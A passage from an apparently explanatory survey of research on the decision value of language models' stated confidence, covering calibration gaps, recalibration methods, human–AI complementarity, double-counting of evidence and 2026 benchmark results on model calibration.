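C(t) = S(t) + Σ f(p) (p − κ(p)), summed over stated values p up to t.

Since S(t) is the sum of f(p)(t − p) over the same values, the stated number cancels, leaving

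C(t) = Σ f(p) (t − κ(p)), summed over stated values p up to t.

The stated confidence determines which answers are in the sum, because a face-value reader skips those at or below her threshold. The track record determines what skipping them is worth. Her average payoff is the model's overall accuracy minus t, plus C(t). The gap of A over B is then

2 × the maximum over t of (C_A(t) − C_B(t)).

Checking thresholds is enough for the same reason as with calibrated signals.

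For the model that always states 95% and is right 70% of the time, C(t) is zero below 95% and t − 0.7 from there on. A bare claim with a known track record is equivalent to a forecaster that always states 70%, so its curve is zero below 70% and t − 0.7 from there on. The curves are furthest apart just below 95%, where the difference approaches 0.25. The gap is therefore 0.5 in favour of the bare claim and zero in the other direction.

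The difference of 0.25 is what a user can lose if she can only choose between acting and not acting. It doubles because the scale also lets her bet against an answer. Suppose she can bet for the answer, gaining 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong, or take the other side of the same bet. Just below t = 0.95, a user who believes the stated 95% bets for the answer and loses 0.25 on average, while one who knows the track record bets against it and gains 0.25, a difference of 0.5.

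If the user would have taken bare claims as certain, those claims are equivalent to forecasts of 100%. The gap is then 0.6 in favour of the stated 95% and zero in the other direction.

### When each option is better for somebody

In both of those comparisons, one of the gaps is zero, so one option is at least as good for every user. Often both gaps are positive, as when we compare the overconfident model from the first section with bare claims that the user knows are right 60% of the time overall. The model states 95% confidence on half of its answers, 90% of which are right, and 85% on the other half, 30% of which are right.

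- Users with thresholds between 60% and 85% are worse off with the stated confidence, because they act on everything when they should act on nothing. The loss approaches 0.25 just below 85%, so the gap in favour of the bare claims is 0.5.
- Users with thresholds between 85% and 90% are better off with it. They act only on the "95%" answers, which are reliable enough for them. The gain is largest at 85%, where it is 0.025, so the gap in favour of the stated confidence is 0.05.
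- Users with thresholds between 90% and 95% are worse off again, because they also act on the "95%" answers, which are not reliable enough for them.

A reader would gain 0.55 if the model's numbers were corrected to 90% and 30%. That gain is the model's calibration decision loss on this scale. It is close to the upper limit of 0.60, which is twice the calibration error of 0.30.

When both gaps are positive, neither option is better at all stakes, but the gaps limit how much a user can lose from the company's choice. Some user could lose up to 0.5 if the company shows the overconfident numbers instead of the bare claims, while no user loses more than 0.05 if it shows the bare claims instead. A company that wants to keep the worst loss small would therefore leave the numbers out.

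But each gap depends only on the user with the largest advantage. If nearly all of the company's users had thresholds between 85% and 90%, those users would be better off with the numbers, and neither gap would change.

The gap is fairly easy to estimate. The company needs a list of answers that records each one's stated confidence and whether it was right, but it doesn't have to calculate the accuracy at every confidence level separately. Feng and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers.

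### Exaggeration does the harm

Miscalibrated numbers don't always hurt a reader who takes them at face value. Feng and colleagues introduce the gap with an example of this, although they present it as the opposite. In the example, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The other gives 99% on every day that turns out wet and 1% on every day that stays dry. Feng and colleagues claim that some users would do worse with the second forecaster because its numbers are slightly off.

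By their own formula, no face-value reader would do better with the constant forecast. A reader with a threshold between 1% and 99% acts on exactly the wet days, which is the best anyone can do. If her threshold is below 1% she acts every day, and if it is above 99% she never acts, just as she would with a constant 50%. The gap in favour of the constant forecast is therefore zero. Hu and Wu's forecaster with 25% and 75% has the same structure and also has no U-calibration error.

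A rain forecaster that gives only 0% or 100%, and is wrong 1% of the time in each case, harms some users. For example, a user with a threshold of 99.5% loses 199 times as much from a wrong action as she gains from a right one. She acts whenever the forecast is 100%, but it rains on only 99% of those days, which is below her threshold, so she loses an average of 0.005 on each of them. If the forecast were always 50%, she would never act. The gap in favour of the constant forecast is 0.01, compared with 0.49 in favour of the 0%-or-100% forecaster, so the harm is small and confined to users with extreme stakes.

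In the first case the stated numbers lie between the overall rate and the true one, and in the second they go past the true one. Comparing the two decisions at each threshold gives a general rule. If a number is at or above the overall rate but no higher than its own track record, the only users who switch to acting because of it have thresholds below that track record, so they gain. The same holds in reverse for numbers below the overall rate. A model whose numbers all err towards its overall accuracy therefore can't leave a face-value reader worse off than bare claims of known reliability would, but a model that exaggerates can. The always-95% model exaggerates on every answer, since its overall accuracy and its track record at 95% are both 70%.

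A slight exaggeration can matter a lot if it crosses a user's threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 51% chance of rain on days that stay dry and 49% on days that turn out wet. Someone with a threshold of 50% would act on every dry day and on no wet ones, and the gap in favour of a constant 50% forecast is about 0.5. Rounding both numbers to 50% would remove the problem. Feng and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no measure can both track the gap closely and change only slightly whenever the stated numbers do.

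Calibration error can jump in the same way even when no user is made worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues start from a constant forecast of 50% and nudge each forecast by a different amount of up to 0.1 percentage points, always towards the actual outcome. Each number now occurs only once, so its track record is either 0% or 100%, about 50 points away. If the numbers aren't sorted into bins, the calibration error rises from zero to about 0.5.

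### Tests on weather and Bitcoin

Feng and colleagues calculated the gap for four language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models gave the probability of an event, such as rain, rather than their confidence in their own answers. The mathematics is the same, since a 70% chance of rain is 70% confidence that it will rain.

For the weather questions, the models received the temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover and air pressure at one time and had to estimate how likely rain was, either on a single day or on two days running. The researchers instructed them in the prompt not to use any other knowledge. For the Bitcoin questions, the models could use the previous 30 days of prices to estimate how likely the closing price was to rise by at least a given amount. There were eight minimum rises, four ranging from $100 to $3,000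 and four from 0.5% to 4%. The researchers chose them so that the most common rise happened 49% of the time and the rarest about 6%. Each model answered each question once, unless its reply was in the wrong format.

Six pairs of models and ten events gave 60 comparisons. One model was seldom at least as good as the other for every user, so the researchers counted two models as comparable on an event if the smaller of their two gaps was within a tolerance. This was true in more than 80% of the comparisons with a tolerance of 0.05, and in nearly all with 0.1. In nearly 60% of the comparisons the larger gap was also above 0.1, so one model was clearly better for some users and never much worse for others. In most of the rest both gaps were small, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

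Whether a gap of 0.1 is small depends on the stakes. A user who only chooses between acting and not acting can lose up to 0.05 per forecast from a gap of that size. With the engraver's payoffs, that maximum would be £25, almost as much as the £30 he gained from the labels in the 100-answer example.

The researchers then looked closely at two pairs that the usual scores couldn't separate.

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Largest advantage over the other model |
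|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain on a single day** | | | |
| Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215, at t = 0.65 |
| Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082, at t = 0.23 |
| **Bitcoin up by at least $100** | | | |
| Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118, at t = 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042, at t = 0.37 |

For rain, Gemini had the better Brier score and Qwen the better calibration error. For Bitcoin, Gemini and GPT-4o mini were almost tied on both scores. In both cases the gap in decision quality was much larger and favoured Gemini, because at the threshold where the models differed most, more of its forecasts were on the same side as the true rate for that forecast. For rain, that threshold was 65%, and the share of forecasts on the same side was 82% for Gemini and 60% for Qwen. For Bitcoin, the threshold was 67%, and the shares were 75% for Gemini and 34% for GPT-4o mini.

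Feng and colleagues conclude that the gap favours Gemini in both cases, but this is true only in the sense that Gemini's largest advantage is bigger than Qwen's. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 23% would have done better with Qwen by 0.041 per forecast. If most of a company's users had similar thresholds, Qwen would be the better choice for rain forecasts.

The Bitcoin comparison is also between two poor forecasters. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which would have beaten both of them on Bitcoin and narrowly beaten Qwen on rain. The price records cover only about 400 days. The gap is the largest difference found at any threshold, which chance tends to inflate, so a gap as small as 0.042 may not mean much.

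### Recalibration that makes decisions worse

A company that finds its model overconfident can recalibrate it by collecting answers, checking them and adjusting the numbers to fit. For a user who already knows the track record this adds nothing, but a face-value reader should benefit, since she acts on the numbers themselves. Feng and colleagues tested six common methods:

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every stated probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a single number. Dividing by more than 1 pulls all the probabilities towards 50%.
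- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.
- Histogram binning sorts the stated probabilities into ranges and replaces each with the share of cases in its range in which the event happened.
- Isotonic regression does the same but lets the data choose the ranges, on the condition that a higher stated probability never becomes a lower one.
- Bayesian binning averages the results of many different ways of choosing the ranges.
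- Scaling binning fits a smooth curve first and then averages its output within ranges.

They fitted each recalibration method on 45% of the data and tested it on the rest, for all 40 combinations of model and event. They then calculated the gap, which is the most that any user could lose by switching from the original numbers to the recalibrated ones. Temperature scaling did worst, with a gap above 0.05 in nearly half of the cases, compared with roughly 30% for histogram binning. Scaling binning did the least harm. Several methods made some users worse off even when they reduced the calibration error.

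This can happen when a method merges answers that a user needs to tell apart. Suppose a company applies histogram binning to the overconfident model above, with one range from 80% to 100%. The "95%" and "85%" answers all become "60%", the share of all answers that are right, and the calibration error falls from 0.30 to zero. A user with a threshold of 87% used to gain 0.015 per question by acting on the "95%" answers, but now she never acts. The engraver, however, is much better off, because he used to cast every plaque and lose £100 per answer, and now he checks every date.

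Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence but changes accurate confidences along with inaccurate ones. Suppose a model states 90% on 80 answers, of which 75% are right, and 99% on another 20, of which 99% are right. Only the first group needs correcting. The temperature that fits these answers best is about 1.74, which turns the 90% into 78% and the 99% into 93%. The calibration error falls from 0.12 to about 0.035, but a user with a threshold of 95% now ignores the 20 answers he used to act on. The engraver again benefits, because he now acts only on those 20 answers, and his average result per answer goes from a £1 loss to a £19 gain.

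In both examples, the harm to some users is smaller than the benefit to others. The measured advantage of the original numbers over the new ones leaves out that benefit, so the test results don't show that recalibration made users worse off on average. Still, given these results, a company can't treat a lower calibration error as proof that recalibration harmed no one.

Feng and colleagues also tried adding the gap to what the methods minimise. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and the first step of scaling binning normally choose their settings by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a score that penalises low probabilities on events that happen and high ones on events that don't. The modified versions minimise

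α × negative log-likelihood + (1 − α) × gap,

where the gap is that of the true track records over the recalibrated numbers, and α sets the balance between the two. This reduced the harm from temperature scaling at every tolerance. It helped Platt scaling and scaling binning only at some. The researchers let α differ from event to event, which gave the modified methods more freedom to fit the data than the originals had, so part of the improvement may come from that.

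## Theory and data: a user who already knows something

So far the engraver has known nothing about a date beyond what the model told him. But he might have lived in the village for years and have a good idea of which dates are hard to establish. If the model states low confidence in exactly those dates, he learns nothing from its stated confidence. Stated confidence helps a user only if it adds to what they already know, so two people with the same threshold can benefit differently from the same number.

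### What the model adds

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the fall in a person's expected loss when she uses it optimally:

v(S) = L₀ − L(S),

where L₀ is the lowest average loss she can achieve without the signal and L(S) is the lowest she can achieve with it. Let H stand for what the user knows and A for what the model supplies. Their joint value, v(A, H), is the fall in expected loss when she has both. The model therefore adds

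v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

Blackwell's theorem implies that the value a model adds to what the user already knows is never negative if the user uses both signals optimally. That added value can be much smaller or much larger than v(A), the model's value on its own.

The table below uses the 100 answers from earlier, 60 labelled "high" (54 right) and 40 labelled "low" (16 right). It shows the average payoff per answer for three engravers who all have a threshold of 80% but know different things.

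| What the engraver can tell for himself | Own knowledge only | With the labels too | Added by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £30 | £30 |
| Which 40 answers are the hard ones | £30 | £30 | £0 |
| That six of the "high" answers are wrong | £0 | £54 | £54 |

The first engraver can't spot any of the errors the labels mark, so the labels keep their full value for him. The second already casts the 60 easier dates and checks the other 40. He would do the same if he followed the labels, so they don't change his decisions.

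The third recognises the six wrong dates that the model labelled "high", perhaps because they belong to another school of the same name. Without the labels, he can rule out those six, but he still has to check every date because 24of the other 94 are also wrong. With the labels, he can cast only the 54 right dates in the "high" group, so the labels are worth more to him than to someone who knows nothing.

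Amin and colleagues give a medical example of the same effect. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. A flag from either source, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above, for example, 50%, neither source can justify it alone, but flags from both can. A model's score on a test without users is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a particular user.

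### Measuring the addition from people's decisions

Researchers can't observe directly what people know, but they can observe what people decide. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use decisions to define the agent-complementary information value of a signal V:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D).

Here D is the agent's decisions, and the agent can be a person, an AI system or both working together. R(D) is the best average payoff someone can get if they see only those decisions and know how they relate to the outcomes. R(D ∪ V) is the best average payoff they can get if they also see the signal, V.

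Because the measure is based on decisions, it counts knowledge that a person doesn't act on as missing. Suppose the second engraver knows which 40 dates are hard but checks every date out of caution. His decisions are always the same, so the measured value of the labels would be the full £30, although he already has the information in them and only needs to use it.

A signal can also seem worthless on its own but be useful in combination with another. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) give the example of two random bits and an outcome that depends only on whether the bits differ, so that knowing one bit helps predict the outcome only if the other is also known. They therefore average a signal's contribution over every combination of the other signals.

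To test whether ACIV predicts which model will help people most, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses each and then revise their guesses after seeing a model's estimate. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values. One model used all six features, with noise added to make it less accurate, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Both models were wrong by a little over 14% on average, but the first had an ACIV of 4.61 percentage points of error, compared with 2.00 for the second.

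People's errors fell by 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 points with the second. Both figures exceed the ACIV because its baseline already makes the best possible use of people's first guesses. The small difference between the models came from the third of participants who also saw an explanation highlighting the features on which the model had information people lacked. Their errors fell by 6.94 points with the first model and 5.31 with the second. If the groups were of similar size, everyone else improved slightly more with the second model, by about 6.3 points against 5.9. So the extra information helped people only when the researchers pointed out where it was. The models gave prices, not confidence levels, but a user who sees "60%" without a reason is in a similar position.

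People also left most of a model's information unused in a deepfake experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. The 5,524 participants estimated how likely a video was to be fake, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimate. Measured by the Brier score, the model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's first estimates contained about 15%, and their revised estimates only about 30%. The 2024 analysis of the same experiment found that people made poor use of flickering faces, which the model used well, and that seeing the model's predictions only partly corrected this.

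In both experiments, the model could add to what the user already knew. The same was true of chest X-rays, where Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports. Each model contained information that the reports lacked, and vice versa.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the records leave two possible dates for the school, 1874 and 1847, which at first seem equally likely. The engraver then finds a parish newsletter that gives 1874, and such newsletters are right 70% of the time. The model's answer, "1874 (70% confident)", is based on the same newsletter. Its stated confidence is accurate but gives the engraver no new information, so the engraver should stay 70% confident in 1874 and call the archivist.

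If he treats the model as an independent source, he will multiply the newsletter's odds of 7 to 3 by the model's odds of 7 to 3 and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. That is above his 80% threshold, so he casts the plaque and loses £50 on average. If the model had used separate evidence of the same quality, 84% would have been correct and casting would have gained him £22 on average.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It can cause accurate information to make decisions worse, which can't happen to a user who knows how the sources are related. The answer "1874" alone could have the same effect if the user took it as confirmation.

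Amin and colleagues work out when the mistake outweighs the benefit. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and her loss is the squared error. There is a large pool of equally reliable clues. She has seen some of them and the AI system has seen some, and each reports an average. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's clues that she has already seen. She knows how reliable each average is but treats the two as independent. Her expected loss is then

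1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The three τ's are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of what she knew at the start, her own clues and the system's clues. The first term is her loss if the sources really were independent, and the second is the loss added by their overlap. Without the system, her loss would be 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 gives her a loss of 0.5 by herself. The table shows what happens when she adds the system.

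| Overlap | System's clues compared with hers | Loss if she allows for overlap | Loss if she ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Half as many | 0.430 | 0.432 |
| 20% | As many | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| 80% | Half as many | 0.493 | 0.528 |
| 80% | As many | 0.474 | 0.511 |

Ignoring the overlap matters little when it is small. At 80% overlap, ignoring it leaves her worse off than she was alone, even though the system would have helped her slightly if she had used it well. In general, any system helps a person who ignores overlap if the overlap is below one half. Above that, it helps her only if τ_A is larger than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 1.2 at 80% overlap in this example. This minimum rises with τ_H, so the more she knows, the better the system has to be to avoid harming her.

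A stronger system's clues may overlap with the user's just as much as a weaker system's do. If the stronger system draws more clues at random from the same pool, such as the public web, the user will already have seen about the same share of them. The overlap changes only when the pool changes, for instance if the system gets access to an archive the user has never visited.

These results depend on the assumption that people ignore overlap entirely. Amin and colleagues support this assumption with experiments on how people combine information, and with a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some situations. A user who partly allows for overlap would lose less.

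### When calibrated confidence clashes with the user's own

Even without double counting, a user can have trouble combining a model's calibrated confidence with her own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person won't become less willing to act when her own confidence or the model's goes up. They prove that such a person can be unable to reach the best decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence is a sound guide on average.

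Their proof uses six equally common combinations of the two kinds of confidence. The table below shows these combinations with numbers chosen to fit the engraver's case. Each cell shows how often answers with that combination are right, and the rows give his confidence in an answer before he sees the model's confidence.

| Engraver's own confidence | Model states 50% | Model states 60% | Model states 90% |
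|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | – | – |
| Medium | 30% | 90% | – |
| High | 90% | 30% | 90% |

The model is calibrated, since each column averages to the number at its top. The engraver's own confidence is also informative, with averages of 30%, 60% and 70% as his confidence rises from low to high. But when the model states 60%, the answers he feels surest about are usually wrong. This could happen with a popular but mistaken local story that he has heard many times and the model has partly learned.

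The best rule is to cast the plaque in the three cells marked 90%. Each of those dates earns £50 on average, or £25 per answer over all six cells. To follow that rule, he must act on a "60%" when he is moderately sure but not when he is very sure. If his willingness to act can only rise with his confidence, then acting in the first case means he must also act in the second, where he loses £250. His best option is then to act only when he is very sure and the model states 90%, which earns about £8 per answer. He would get £0 using his own confidence alone, so he gains from the model's number, but much less than he could.

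Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose an alignment condition that rules out such clashes:

Pr(right | h, b) ≤ Pr(right | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

where h and h′ are levels of the user's confidence and b and b′ are levels of the model's. In words, if both are at least as confident in one group of answers as in another, that group must be right at least as often. When the condition holds, some rule under which trust rises with confidence is also the best rule overall. Small violations do limited damage. By their formula, if no violation exceeds one percentage point, the engraver can lose at most £7 per answer compared with the best rule.

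One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the table, the model would show "90%" instead of "60%" when the engraver is moderately sure, and "30%" when he is very sure. He would have to state how sure he is before seeing the model's number, which chat assistants don't normally require.

Alignment should also make the best rule easier to discover. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that a user of an aligned model only needs to learn one cut-off in the model's confidence for each level of her own confidence. If she has five levels and the model has twenty, she needs to learn five cut-offs, whereas without alignment she may need to learn a separate decision for each of the hundred combinations.

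### Tests of alignment

The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data from 471 people on four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, whether an online comment was sarcastic, which American city a photograph showed, and whether a person's income was above $50,000. People gave their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's. In all four tasks, the higher the classifier's confidence, the more people raised their own, as the theory assumes. Their final confidence also separated the two possible answers better than their initial confidence in every task, as measured by AUROC. It did better than the classifier's confidence only in the city task, where the researchers found a single violation of alignment.

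That fits the theory, but the shortfall wasn't consistently larger where the violations were larger. For paintings, the worst violation was about 6 percentage points, and people's AUROC was well below the classifier's (0.820 against 0.867). For incomes, the worst violation was about 30 points, and people almost matched the classifier (0.799 against 0.800). The four tasks also differ in many other ways.

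Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, therefore varied alignment within one task in an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change the guess. The system was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw.

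In the least aligned group, the worst violation was 20 percentage points, compared with 6 and 10 in the other two. When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess.

Not all of that difference is due to alignment. To create the least aligned group, the researchers skewed the visible cards towards the system's probability, so participants and the system tended to make the same mistakes. The system then had fewer chances to correct them, as it would with any user whose knowledge overlapped with its own.

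A fourth group gives a fairer test. Its participants saw cards skewed in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the system for each level of participants' confidence. This partly fixed the alignment, reducing the worst violation from 20 points to 12. Participants ended up with the best guess only about two points more often, whether or not they had started with it, though the evidence was weak for those who hadn't.

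### Do models and people doubt the same answers?

How much a model's confidence helps ordinary users depends on whether the model is unsure about the same things they are. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared ten small Llama and Mistral models with people's answers to 2,998 survey questions. They measured human uncertainty by how evenly respondents split between the options, and model uncertainty by how widely each model spread its probability over possible next words. Several measures of model uncertainty had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement in every model. But most of the questions were about opinions, so the result doesn't show that models and people are unsure about the same facts.

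The result was weaker for factual questions. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested 30 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. On 421 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, the models' uncertainty had a weak to moderate correlation with that of older adults who had answered the same questions. The correlation was weaker in models trained to follow instructions than in versions without that training, although the instruction-trained models are closer to chat assistants. It almost disappeared when the questions had no answer options. For these, the researchers measured human uncertainty by how long people took to answer.

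The models' uncertainty was still well calibrated on the open-ended questions, so it may flag errors that people wouldn't suspect on their own. But calibration alone doesn't prove that the uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Models' internal activations may match human uncertainty more closely than their outputs do. For Gemma 2 9B, the best correlation with human uncertainty was 0.32 using output probabilities and about 0.6 using internal activations. Neither measure is stated confidence, and the uncertainty of a larger model that states its confidence in words could overlap with people's more or less than that of these small models does.

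These correlations describe groups, and an individual user may be far from the average. A novice in local history can't tell which dates are hard to establish, so the model's confidence is mostly new information to her and keeps nearly all its value if it is accurate. She also has little knowledge of her own to count twice, but she can't easily notice when the number is wrong.

An expert who can already tell which dates are hard gains less from the model's stated confidence. If she has read the sources the model learned from, she is also at greater risk of mistaking its agreement for independent confirmation. The stated confidence is most useful to her when it is low for an answer she was sure of, or when the model has used a source she hasn't seen. She can't recognise the second case from a percentage alone, because she needs to know where the model's confidence comes from.

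## Tests on models alone: how much numerical confidence reveals and what a decision rule gains

To find out how often a model's answers are correct when it states 90% confidence, researchers ask it questions with known answers, have it state its confidence in each answer, and calculate the share of correct answers at each confidence level. No users take part, so the results show what people could gain from the numbers if they used them well.

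### Frontier models in 2026

The strongest models' numerical confidence is now fairly informative. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) compares models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
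| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column, which isn't part of the benchmark, gives the score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy, a, for every answer. That score is a × (1 − a). Someone who sees bare claims and knows the model's accuracy could likewise assign a to every answer.

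Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini's is due more to its higher accuracy. Claude's stated confidence improves on the constant figure by 0.079, and Gemini's by 0.040. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, does no better than the constant figure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse than the constant figure, so readers who take its stated confidence at face value would on average be better off without it, provided they knew the model was right 55% of the time. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

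Discrimination varies a lot between models and between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured it for 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.806, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.765 and GPT-5.4 only 0.649. GPT-oss-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, scored 0.793. Across six subject areas, GPT-5.4's AUROC ranged from 0.818 down to 0.539, which is barely better than chance. A user who asks about only one subject could find the model's stated confidence much more or less useful than its overall AUROC suggests.

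Some smaller tests give higher figures. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. But Sonnet 5 made only eight errors, so moving one of them from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would have lowered its score by 0.125.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) also bases some of its scores on very few errors. On 108 medical questions, GPT-5 scored 0.919 with six errors, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.786 with four. GPT-5 nano's low score of 0.644 is more reliable because the model made 31 errors.

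The newest figures are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, from *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026). They are based on the probability each model gave its chosen option, not on the separate confidence value that some models also returned. Luna's AUROC was 0.876 (0.77–0.96) and Sol's, without reasoning, was 0.782 (0.64–0.91), with the wide uncertainty ranges in parentheses. On an easier exam, both models made too few errors for the researchers to measure discrimination.

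When a model makes very few errors, even perfect confidence scores are worth little to most users. If a model got 96% of dates right, the engraver could cast them all and earn £80 per answer on average. Scores that identified every error would raise this to £96.

Stated confidence could help most on harder questions, but it is also least accurate there. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on two difficult exams. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's average stated confidence was 94% and its calibration error was 0.06. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, its confidence was still 89%, but its calibration error rose to 0.51. A model's track record on one kind of question can therefore be badly misleading about another.

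### Small open models

Small open models, which people can download and run on their own computers, state much less reliable numbers. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The models got 16–29% of the answers right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On four easier tests, their stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers, and sometimes better.

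A model may also fail to give a usable number. With one wording of the instructions, software could extract a confidence figure from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies about film reviews. Other wordings worked far better, so averaging across all of them would have hidden the failure.

A small model's internal activations can contain useful information that its stated confidence doesn't convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but answered only 57% correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations reached 0.837 on the same questions.

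Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how often it had answered a question correctly in ten tries. The planned version of this training failed. A version he devised afterwards raised the AUROC to 0.774, but the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers it gave 5% were right 22% of the time, and those it gave 95% were right 77% of the time.

The training also reduced the share of right answers from 57% to 50%, so it didn't meet the condition under which adding confidence can't hurt. For a user who knows both track records and has a threshold of 70%, the average payoff on the common scale rises from zero to about 0.04. For the quiz player, who should act on every answer either way, it falls from 0.37 to 0.30.

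### Round numbers and the wording of the request

Models still state their confidence in a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight confidence values across the dataset: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 95%. The researchers saw the same tendency on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

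This leaves users with few cut-offs to choose from. The engraver's threshold of 80% falls between two of the values, so he acts on "85%" but not on "75%", as a user with a threshold of 76% would. Suppose a company wants at least 98% of the labels it accepts to be right. If it rejects the least confident 23.6% of labels, 97.9% of the rest are right, just short of its target. The next possible cut-off rejects 39.7%, and 98.7% of the rest are right.

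Merdjanovska and colleagues made the scale finer by using the probabilities the model assigned to each possible digit. If the model writes "95" but "85" was nearly as probable, the score falls between the two. With this method, the company could reach 98% by rejecting only 28.1% of the labels. The average AUROC over the four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the benefit came mainly from having more cut-offs to choose from.

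Stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones poorly when nearly all the values are close to the top of the scale. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average confidence of 88.9%, compared with 95–99% for other models. It was also the only model whose stated confidence did much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812. When Gemini judged in a second step whether its answer was true, the AUROC fell to 0.507, though the second step helped some other models.

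Even small changes in the wording of the request can change a model's stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash by keeping each answer fixed and asking about it in different ways. One version asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 100%. The confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4–9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. The engraver uses the same threshold, so the wording alone would have changed how he treated up to one date in eleven.

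### What the number adds to other evidence

A model's stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones and still be redundant if other evidence already does so. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap using the reasoning that models write before answering.

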